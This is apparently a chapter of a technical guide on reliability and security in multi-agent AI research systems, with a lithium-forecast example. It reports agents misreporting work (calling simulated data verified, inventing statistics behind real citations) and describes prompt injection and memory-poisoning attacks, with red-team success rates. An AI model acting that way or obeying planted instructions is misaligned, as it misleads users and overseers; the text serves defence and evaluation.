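The worker's report on the Harrow mine was correct. Other reports won't be, even when nobody is trying to mislead the worker, and the running model can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct report. Five faults are worth separating, because they call for different checks:

| Fault | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False source | The owner's quarterly report overstates the pile of leftover ore | Find evidence that doesn't come from the owner |
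| True source misread | The quarterly report counts tonnes of a lithium compound, and the worker gives the figure as lithium metal | Compare the claim with the page |
| Claim with no source | The worker finds no tonnage and supplies a plausible one | Look for the figure on the cited page |
| Hedge lost in summary | The owner expects "up to 6,000 tonnes if the plant runs all year", and the worker writes "6,000 tonnes" | Compare the wording of the claim with the page |
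| Sound report misused | The running model adds the 6,000 tonnes to a total that already includes them | Compare the running model's draft with the report |

*W&D* (2026) describes two agents that were asked what share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to United Nations data. The agent that made one search at a time relied on an unofficial database and so answered wrongly. The agent that sent several searches at once also found the UN's own report and used that.

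Research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Some of these failures are probably loosely placed citations, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

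Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, separated invented claims from badly cited ones. They ran six research agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. The agents had retrieved no support for 10–15% of their claims. Another 7–21% were supported by a different document from the one cited.

Lost hedges are harder to count. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. A worker that has to compress two hundred pages into 300 words may well drop qualifiers such as "up to" and "if". Models also restate plans as facts when they rewrite their own notes.

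### How errors add up

Suppose the lithium forecast rests on 20 findings, each right with probability 0.95, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, one of the 20 findings is wrong, but there is a 64% chance of at least one error. For a 90% chance that all 20 are right, each would have to be right 99.5% of the time. A wrong closing date for a tiny mine may change nothing, while a wrong figure for Harrow changes the whole forecast, so it makes sense to spend most of the checking on the few findings that affect the forecast most.

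The assumption that the findings are independent is doubtful. In an extreme case, all 20 come from one database that has a 0.95 chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The chance that all 20 findings are right is then 0.95, compared with 0.36 under independence, but there is also a 0.05 chance that all 20 are wrong. Shared errors are more clearly harmful when several workers answer the same question, because the running model is likely to treat their agreement as confirmation.

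Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err on 10% of claims, they both err on 1% of claims when their errors are independent and on 4.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. In tests of 15 open models, an average of 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false.

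Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With φ = 0.391, the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, when independent errors would have made them right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted as right whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

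Other tests also suggest that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The most relevant figure for a supply forecast may be from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

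Those studies compared different models, but workers usually share one model and one search engine, and often read the same web page. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a model repeatedly extracted an estimate from the same document, and its errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Combining the reports as if they were independent produced severe overconfidence. The calculated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate pieces of evidence.

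Different wording is weak evidence that reports have different sources. Three articles that confirm Harrow's tonnage in different words may all rest on one press release. When Bara tested software that groups similar reports to remove duplicates, rewording the reports changed the number of groups much more than changing the number of original sources did.

Workers can also influence each other. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) gives an example in which agents that shared a store of messages had to name the author of some papers. Every agent in the groups of two and four gave the same wrong name, while every agent in a group of eight gave the right one. In another CORAL research run that Zhang and colleagues examined, two agents made nearly identical changes to the same program, and one filed its result as an independent confirmation.

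### Where errors in the final report begin

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether workers, which often run on cheaper models and do all the reading, cause most of the mistakes in a finished report. They studied the three open-source research systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026. In each, an orchestrator assigns research and assembles the final report, much as a running model does. Searchers retrieve and condense web pages, and researchers use that text to write notes for the orchestrator.

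AI-Q, from the chip company Nvidia, uses GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small open model as researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as orchestrator, with smaller versions of GPT-5 below it and a separate reporter that drafts the chapters. TrajectoryKit uses the small open model gpt-oss-20b for everything. Each system wrote reports on 20 questions, and Hirsch and colleagues traced errors as follows:

1. They found sentences in the final report that needed a citation but whose citations didn't support them.
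2. For each one, they looked for supporting passages in the text the orchestrator had received. If the passages didn't fully support the sentence, the orchestrator had made up at least part of it.
3. If the passages did support it, they checked the citations. The orchestrator was at fault if it had relied on an uncited passage, left out its own citations or cited too few of the necessary sources.
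4. If the orchestrator had done nothing wrong, they moved to the agent that had written the supporting passage and repeated the test. They stopped when they found a fault or reached an original web page.

They also sampled sentences from each agent and tested them in the same way, whether or not the sentences influenced the final report.

| Result | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
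| Final claims that their citations support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Researchers' sentences with a mistake | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |

Most final errors began with the orchestrator, even in the two systems where it was much more careful than its researchers. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the traced errors began with the orchestrator and the other 47.4% with the reporter, so none began with an agent doing research.

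Citation errors made up about 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and 99% in MS-Agent, which sometimes cited codes for internal notes that mean nothing to a reader. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator correctly repeated how long central banks hold certain investments, but cited a different World Bank document from the one its researcher had used. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, since 95% of its errors were inventions. The orchestrator typically attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real source.

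Workers make plenty of mistakes, but many never reach the final report, and the running model adds its own as it writes. A developer who improves only the workers would leave most of the report's errors in place.

The method exaggerates the orchestrator's share of errors. It tests the orchestrator first and stops at the first fault, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. It also counts a true sentence with a missing citation as an error. However, counting only invented claims gives a similar result for AI-Q, with about 60 from the orchestrator and 13 from the researchers. GPT-5 mini made the judgements, which matched the labels people had agreed on for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

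Some worker errors do reach the reader. In another AI-Q run, a search tool's summary included a claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. A researcher agent repeated the claim and cited those pages. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note accurately, so the reader received the unsupported claim with links to real articles.

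### How errors survive

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) examines how errors persist in long runs. It covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Claude read the full record of each run and noted where the error began, where it spread and when it became visible.

Errors typically entered early, 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the mistaken belief or decision at a median of five recorded steps before the failure became visible. Counting all actions, the median distance from the error to the visible failure was 5.5 actions, or about two thirds of the run, in the 88 runs where the researchers could measure it.

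In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its context but did not act on it. In 41 of these, the agent never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 it acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

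A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent used the evidence and recovered. The researchers report no systematic human check of Claude's annotations, though they reviewed by hand the 11 runs in which Claude placed the origin after the step people had labelled decisive. Claude's origin and the human-labelled step were at most one step apart in 59% of the 88 runs. The agents also didn't cause every failure. In over half of one system's runs, a content filter stopped the main agent and the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written.

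Errors become harder to spot as agents build on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) altered 346 numbers in financial research, then passed the research through an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, all of them small models. For example, they might change Boeing's cost of sales from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst would then calculate an 8.3% increase using the altered figure, and the writer would attribute the increase to supply chain problems. Without access to the sources, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the altered numbers in the research given to the analyst and 50.9% in the reviewer's output.

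### Checks on a report

The simplest check is to have the running model open the pages a worker cites. This can expose a misreading, an invented figure or a dropped qualification, but not an error in the source itself, because the page agrees with the report. Checking only that the links work catches much less. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. Onweller and colleagues' results show how many claims could still be unsupported by the pages they cite, even when the links work.

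If the running model opened every page, it would also fill the context window that the worker was meant to keep free. The worker can instead return the exact passage behind each important claim, which uses less context. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with extracts from the pages they cited. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions, with no clear change in report quality. The estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The running model should still open the page behind a figure as important as Harrow's, because an extract can omit a footnote.

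It is better to check a finding before anything depends on it. In another of Singh and Pawar's experiments, 16.2% of the errors survived when software checked the numbers against the source data after each agent, and 58.4% survived when it checked only once, at the end. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since no agent remained to correct errors after the final check. The experiment also relied on having the right numbers on file, which a research worker rarely has.

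A second worker can look for evidence against the finding. For Harrow, its brief might be:

> Another worker reports that Harrow's plant will supply 6,000 tonnes of lithium next year from leftover ore. Find the best evidence that this is wrong, starting with sources that don't rely on the owner. Quote what you find. If you find nothing against the figure, tell me where you looked.

Of these checks, only this one might expose a false source. The second worker needs search tools, because a skeptical worker without them catches only what looks implausible. When Singh and Pawar gave five models the altered research without its sources, the models caught 51–87% of the errors. They did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages because a wrong dollar amount often looks reasonable. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74%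 of their failed runs, but they didn't rerun any of those runs with a checker.

A worker told to refute a claim may find fault with it even when it is true, as the memory checkers did when they had more details to confirm. The running model should therefore weigh the objection and its source before accepting the second verdict.

Using a different model as the checker seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

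Their formula helps explain why. If both models accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance of a shared error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers that chance to 2.9%. The more accurate checker is therefore the better choice, even if it comes from the same company. Some errors would survive any choice of checker. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

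Developers can also require workers to state their uncertainty. A number such as "90% confident" is of limited use, because models' stated confidence often doesn't track their internal confidence, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good their explanations were. Facts that the running model can check are more useful, such as whether the tonnage is a forecast or a measurement, who first published it and what the worker couldn't find.

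Stating a doubt clearly doesn't help unless the running model acts on it. In 14 of Wang and colleagues' runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking others to verify something, but no other agent checked. A harness could prevent this by marking the finding as unconfirmed and withholding the forecast from the client until the running model has either resolved the doubt or stated it in the forecast.

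None of these checks on the worker would catch a running model that misuses a sound report. That requires comparing the finished draft with the reports, sentence by sentence, ideally in a fresh session that didn't write the draft. Instructions can also help somewhat. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, which raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6%.

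## Hostile text in the sources workers read

The mistakes described so far were unintentional. But anyone can publish a web page about lithium, and may do so knowing that AI agents will read it.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions for a model in a source it reads. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent also forwards the messages. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only has to place the text where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, a document or a database record.

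The attack can work because the brief and the page reach the worker as tokens in the same context window. Developers train models to follow the brief and ignore instructions in pages, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

Unlike an injection, misinformation doesn't change the worker's task. If a page falsely gives Harrow's output as 60,000 tonnes, a worker that believes it returns a wrong figure but still follows its brief. An injection might make the worker skip the regulator's notices, stop after one page or send its notes to a stranger. A second worker can often expose a false tonnage by finding a better source, but it is less reliable against an injection because it may read the same page and follow the same instructions.

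Hostile pages exist outside the laboratory. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injections, includes 32,187 test cases with injections that appeared on live web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. The count doesn't measure what share of web pages are hostile.

### From a page into memory

The immediate damage a hijacked worker can do depends on its tools. A worker that can send email or edit files can do what the attacker wants directly, while one that can only search and read can do harm mostly through the report it returns.

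The worker's separate context partly protects the running model, because hostile text on a page often won't make it into the worker's summary. An ordinary worker also has little to leak beyond its brief, but a fork could leak the whole conversation, so it is a poor choice for reading unfamiliar websites.

This protection fails if the running model accepts the worker's report without checking it. A hijacked worker can return a false finding or a request to send the draft to a new address. The report comes from a session the running model started, and it lacks the odd formatting that might have made the original page look suspicious. The running model may also be able to send the email even if the worker could not.

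*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested this kind of trust by giving one of four workers a harmful goal. Even when another worker contradicted the harmful response, the running model acted on the harmful response 72.0% of the time, on average across 16 combinations of model and harness. The running model obtained the harmful response in 25.9% of tasks, and this share rose to 74.6% when the labels showing which workers came from its own model family were reversed.

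If the running model saves the false finding, a single attack can affect every later session that relies on the note. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that research teams had demonstrated four kinds of attack on AI agents, including planted memories, within ten days in July 2026. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), studies of these attacks measure what an agent does after it retrieves a poisoned record. A false note about Harrow could go unused for weeks and cause harm only when the model next updates the forecast.

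OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, but with the text planted outside the agent's own notes. An agent on a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board stored in the browser's cache. The board contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a normal failure rate. However, an agent might trust its own notes more than a stranger's message board.

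### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic tested browsing agents in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic made sure the agent always encountered the attack, and a program checked whether the attack worked. In the table, auto mode adds probes that check tool results for injections and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

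| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% |

The zeros are encouraging but don't establish that auto mode stops every attack. Even if attacks could breach 2.7% of environments like these, a sample of 110 would still have a 5% chance of containing no breach. The attackers also hadn't practised against the newer models. The table is already slightly out of date, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

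A safeguard against cybersecurity misuse made prompt injection a worse problem. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, a classifier passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded in tests of Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards, 20 succeeded against Opus 4.8 after such a switch.

Success rates are much higher when attackers can practise on the test itself. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan used an attacking program trained on those same scenarios. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the program succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Probes reduced these rates to 12.80% and 18.21%. Anthropic treats this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts. The test also covered coding rather than browsing, so a research worker's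 rate could be quite different.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, even though participants could see the agent's full conversation. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it. Model family and training methods affected robustness more than capability did, so a developer can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant to these attacks.

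Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported chances of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the comparison between Fable and Astra is rough. The benchmark counts harmful actions such as stealing data or making payments, so a worker that obeyed a page and left the regulator's notice out of its report would pass.

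Models have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers given 200 attempts at a screen-operating version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 78.6% of the time. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios (14%) with Fable 5.1, though the attacks may have changed in between.

Low rates can still add up over a long task. If the lithium model's workers read 200 pages for each of 20 questions, they read 4,000 pages. Suppose one page in a thousand is hostile and each attack succeeds 2.64% of the time, as in the browser test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards. The chance that at least one of the four attacks succeeds is

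1 − (1 − 0.0264)⁴ ≈ 10%

A detector would reduce this, but it could also flag harmless pages. If it flagged 1% of them, it would flag about 40 harmless pages while catching at most four hostile ones. Workers that discarded every flagged page would then lose some good sources, and an attacker might try to get a rival's page flagged.

### Separating reading from acting

Anthropic warns that any agent is vulnerable to hostile text if it can both read private data and act for the user. A developer can therefore let the Harrow worker search and read, but deny it access to email, the client's files and the running model's memory. A hijacked worker then has few ways to cause harm directly.

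This also means the worker can do less. If it finds a spreadsheet of monthly output, it may have to return the numbers for the running model to analyse. The brief should also leave out confidential information, because even a search query sends text to an outside company. This conflicts with the advice to explain why the question matters. Knowing about the expected shortfall of 40,000 tonnes helps the worker judge its sources, but the client may want to keep that figure private.

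Limiting the worker's tools doesn't stop it from reporting a false finding. It also doesn't stop the running model from using its own tools to carry out a request in the worker's report, so the report needs limits too.

### Restricting what a report can do

One option is to require a fixed form, with software that rejects anything else. For Harrow, the form might allow three answers (open, shut or unclear), the month of the latest evidence within the past year, and next year's output as a whole number of thousands of tonnes from 0 to 50. There are then only

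3 × 12 × 51 = 1,836

possible reports, and none of them can contain a sentence telling the running model to send an email. But the form also has no place for the news that the plant is processing leftover ore. A box for comments or quotations would fix this, but would let instructions through again. The form is therefore best for narrow questions whose possible answers the running model can list in advance. An attacker can still make the worker enter the wrong tonnage.

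For other questions, the harness can mark the report as data and tell the running model not to follow any instructions in it. This is easy to do, but the model may then ignore good advice, such as a worker's suggestion to check a later notice from the regulator. The model may also fail to follow the harness's instruction. Training helps. On OpenAI's automated tests, the share of indirect injections that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. However, OpenAI also used an automated attacker to train Astra, so the model may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. A report's claims can still be false even if the model treats the report as data.

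The harness can also hide the names and model families of workers, so the running model must judge their reports by content. When Mao and colleagues tried this with Minimax-M3 as the running model, it missed fewer signs of danger in all three harnesses. But final harm rose slightly in two of them, and the average task in one took 270 seconds instead of 153. Proving that the labels were genuine was worse, with harm rising in all three harnesses, though only marginally in one. A genuine label shows which model wrote a report, but that model may have just read a hostile page.

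### Keeping source marks in memory

A stored finding's provenance record can also help after an attack if it lists every page that influenced the finding, not only the pages cited. The harness should make this list from the pages the worker opened, because a hijacked worker might cite only the owner's quarterly report and leave out the page that hijacked it.

A stricter harness could also block important actions that depend on unvetted websites. The difficulty is that the marks spread. If one finding in ten comes from such a site, the chance that a forecast based on 20 independent findings includes at least one is

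1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The harness would then block most forecasts until someone had vetted the sites. Marks also don't protect against a hostile page on a site everyone trusts, at least until somebody notices it.

### Approval before consequential actions

The harness can require approval before the model sends an email, spends money or deletes a file. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to ask the user first. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve. It was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests weren't specifically about injections, so the policy could help more or less against a deliberate attack.

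Another agent can do the checking, but this takes time and may achieve little. When Mao and colleagues required a check before Minimax-M3's workers changed any files, the average task in one harness took 341 seconds instead of 153. The final harm score, where higher is worse, fell only from 17.6 to 17.3 in that harness and rose by about a point in the other two. The timing of a correction seems to matter. In their main experiments, among tasks where all four workers had reported and at least one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% when the running model corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

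How well approval works also depends on what the approver can see. A request to send the lithium forecast to the client looks normal, even if a hostile page supplied the figure for Harrow. The approver would have to open the sources to find the problem, and the harm would come later, when the client bought lithium based on the forecast.

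## Research loops that run without a person

A model can ask for approval to send every email because it sends few of them. But the lithium model raises dozens of questions a week, often at night, and the client uses it partly to avoid answering them. A research loop repeats the cycle of question, research, finding and new question without a person approving each turn. Skipping approval can be sensible for a single question, but the loop can still go wrong over hundreds of turns, even if the workers never read a hostile page.

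### The argument for not asking

The argument for leaving the person out has four premises:

1. The answer lies in sources and doesn't depend on anyone's wishes or authority.
2. The running model can check the answer.
3. Someone can undo a mistake before it does harm.
4. Waiting for a person costs more than the mistakes that person would prevent.

If all four hold, asking is a waste of time. The table tests them on three questions from the lithium task.

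| Premise | Has Harrow reopened? | Would the client rather overpay or run short? | May the model email Harrow's owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer lies in sources | Yes | Only if the client has written it down | Only if a written policy covers it |
| Model can check it | Mostly | No | Only against such a policy |
| Mistake can be undone | Until the client acts on the forecast | Until the client acts on the forecast | No |
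| Waiting costs more | Usually | Often not | Rarely |

The mine is the easiest case, because the client probably knows nothing about it beyond the public record. The answer can still depend on timing, because a wrong tonnage does little harm while the forecast is a draft but a lot once the client has signed a contract based on it. The model might reasonably settle the question alone on Monday but ask someone to look at the evidence on Friday, an hour before the signing.

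A worker could research how other battery makers buy lithium and return a well-sourced report, but the report wouldn't show what this client prefers. If the client once stated a preference in an email, the question becomes factual, although the client may have changed their mind since. The model can prepare the forecast for both preferences while it waits for a reply, and leave the recommendation open.

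Harrow's owner could settle the tonnage in one reply, so an email might be the best research available. A worker can find the email address but can't grant permission to use it. Nobody can take the email back once it's sent, and it might tell the owner that a large buyer expects a shortage. The client could grant permission in advance with a policy, such as allowing the model to ask companies factual questions as long as it doesn't name the client. The model would then only have to check that its email complies.

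The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic, much like the rule for delegating to a worker. Suppose the planned step is wrong with probability q, a person would notice with probability d, and the mistake would otherwise do damage D. If asking costs w in delay and the person's time, the model should ask when

q·d·D > w

Suppose w is $50. For the mine, q might be 0.1, d might be 0.2 because the client has no special knowledge, and D might be $500 for redoing the work. Asking would prevent $10 of damage on average, which is less than w, so the model should carry on without asking. For the email, q might also be 0.1, but d is 0.9 because the client knows what has to stay secret, and D is $20,000. Asking would then prevent $1,800 of damage on average, so it is clearly worthwhile.

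The argument is good for many questions of public fact. Its weakness in practice is that the running model judges whether the premises hold, and a model that overestimates its knowledge may also overestimate its ability to check an answer. The harness should therefore decide some cases by the type of action. For example, an email to a new address should always need permission, however confident the model is.

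### When agents ask and when people step in

Models differ greatly in how often they contact a person. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a tool for messaging their operator and ran each one for ten cycles. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.7 messages per run and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3. These agents had no task, so many of the messages were conversation rather than requests for a decision. The models are also old now. The experiment is decent evidence that the tendency to ask varies by model, but it doesn't show whether a model asks at the right moments.

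In roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful coding-agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). An intervention could be a correction or just a missing piece of information, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without it. But a loop without a person would probably have failed at a good part of them.

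In an Anthropic example described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This was a sensible point to ask for approval, because deployment affected other people's work and required someone's authority. The earlier steps didn't need a person, since Claude could check the diagnosis and undo the repair.

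### How one question starts 84 workers

A research loop can keep running because each answer can lead to new questions. For example, when the lithium model receives a report that Harrow's plant is processing leftover ore, it generates questions about how large the pile is, how much lithium it contains and whether the plant's permit covers it.

Suppose the model starts four workers for every question, and each worker's finding raises one new question. With three levels of questions, the number of workers is

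4 + 4² + 4³ = 4 + 16 + 64 = 84

Three levels of delegation create 84 workers in total, and five create 1,364. At $0.50 per worker, three levels cost $42 and five cost $682. If each worker takes eight minutes and all the workers at one level run in parallel, five levels take 40 minutes. A person who checks once an hour could miss the whole run.

Real loops branch less regularly, because many findings raise no question worth pursuing. If each worker leads on average to m further workers and m is below 1, a question that starts with four workers eventually uses

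4 / (1 − m)

workers on average. This comes to 8 workers if m is 0.5 and 40 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the average has no limit unless the harness imposes one. In the regular example m is 4, so a small improvement in the model's choice of follow-up questions wouldn't be enough to contain it.

A depth limit is the simplest control. SearchSwarm's workers can't start workers of their own, which is a limit of one level. With four workers per question, a limit of two levels would allow 20 workers. But a question's depth is a poor measure of its importance. The size of the ore pile is a second-level question that changes the forecast, while many first-level questions don't. A depth limit also doesn't stop a running model from finishing one tree of questions and starting another, so a loop that runs for weeks also needs a limit on the total number of workers.

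### Budgets and stopping rules

A budget should cover the whole tree of workers. With a limit of $1 per worker, 1,364 workers can still spend $1,364. A limit of $20 for the whole question about Harrow caps total spending no matter how many workers the model starts.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways that agents misused a budget. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent each time, although it could check its spending and the researchers had encouraged it to use the money. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions and spent the full amount in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of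 the money trying different hypotheses before it began a larger test of one of them, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

The cap stopped Sol at $3,000, but it couldn't make Sol divide the money sensibly. A harness could reserve part of the budget for later stages, for example by blocking new searches on Harrow once only a fifth of the money is left and keeping that fifth for checking and writing.

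Spending on agents can be high without being wasteful. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, and the figure for October was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI. For the heaviest users it reached $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reported in TechRadar. OpenAI's figures use the prices it charges customers, so its actual costs may be lower, and the research may have been worth the money. The CORAL run described earlier is a clearer case of waste, because it used more than 750 million tokens after its last improvement.

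To avoid that kind of waste, a loop needs a rule for stopping before the money runs out. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Colombo*, describe a research system with an unusually clear one. Colombo studies how efficiently a method can solve certain optimisation problems. For each problem it records

L ≤ N* ≤ U

where N* is the lowest possible cost of solving the problem, L is a cost that no method can avoid, and U is a cost that some known method achieves. Its workers try to raise L and lower U. If the two meet, the system has found N* and that line of research is finished. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Colombo has found optimal or nearly optimal rates for more than fifty problems.

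The lithium model can use a similar rule. If Harrow will supply between 0 and 6,000 tonnes next year, the shortfall is between 34,000 and 40,000 tonnes. If the client should buy early at both ends of that range, the loop can stop, because more research on the ore pile can't change the advice. These estimates are less certain than mathematical bounds, since a reopened mine could push output far above 6,000 tonnes. The rule still eliminates most follow-up questions that would otherwise seem worth sending to a worker.

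Stopping when a reviewer approves the work is riskier. Kirgis and colleagues had a separate agent review each draft paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. A loop that stopped only on approval would have continued until it ran out of money. A lenient reviewer could instead end the work too soon.

### Drift from the original question

A loop can stay within its budget and still research the wrong thing. The lithium model might go from Harrow's ore pile to the process for treating the ore, to a patent on that process, and then to a lawsuit over the patent. Each question follows from the last finding, but the lawsuit has no bearing on next year's supply. The model drifts because it compares each new question with the previous one instead of with the client's question.

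Szeider's experiment is an extreme case, because there was no original question at all. The instructions told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agents could keep notes and message the operator, but could do nothing else outside their own text. In 18 runs with six models, every agent found something to do:

- Seven invented projects and worked through them.
- Four ran experiments on their own thinking.
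- Seven developed theories about their own nature.

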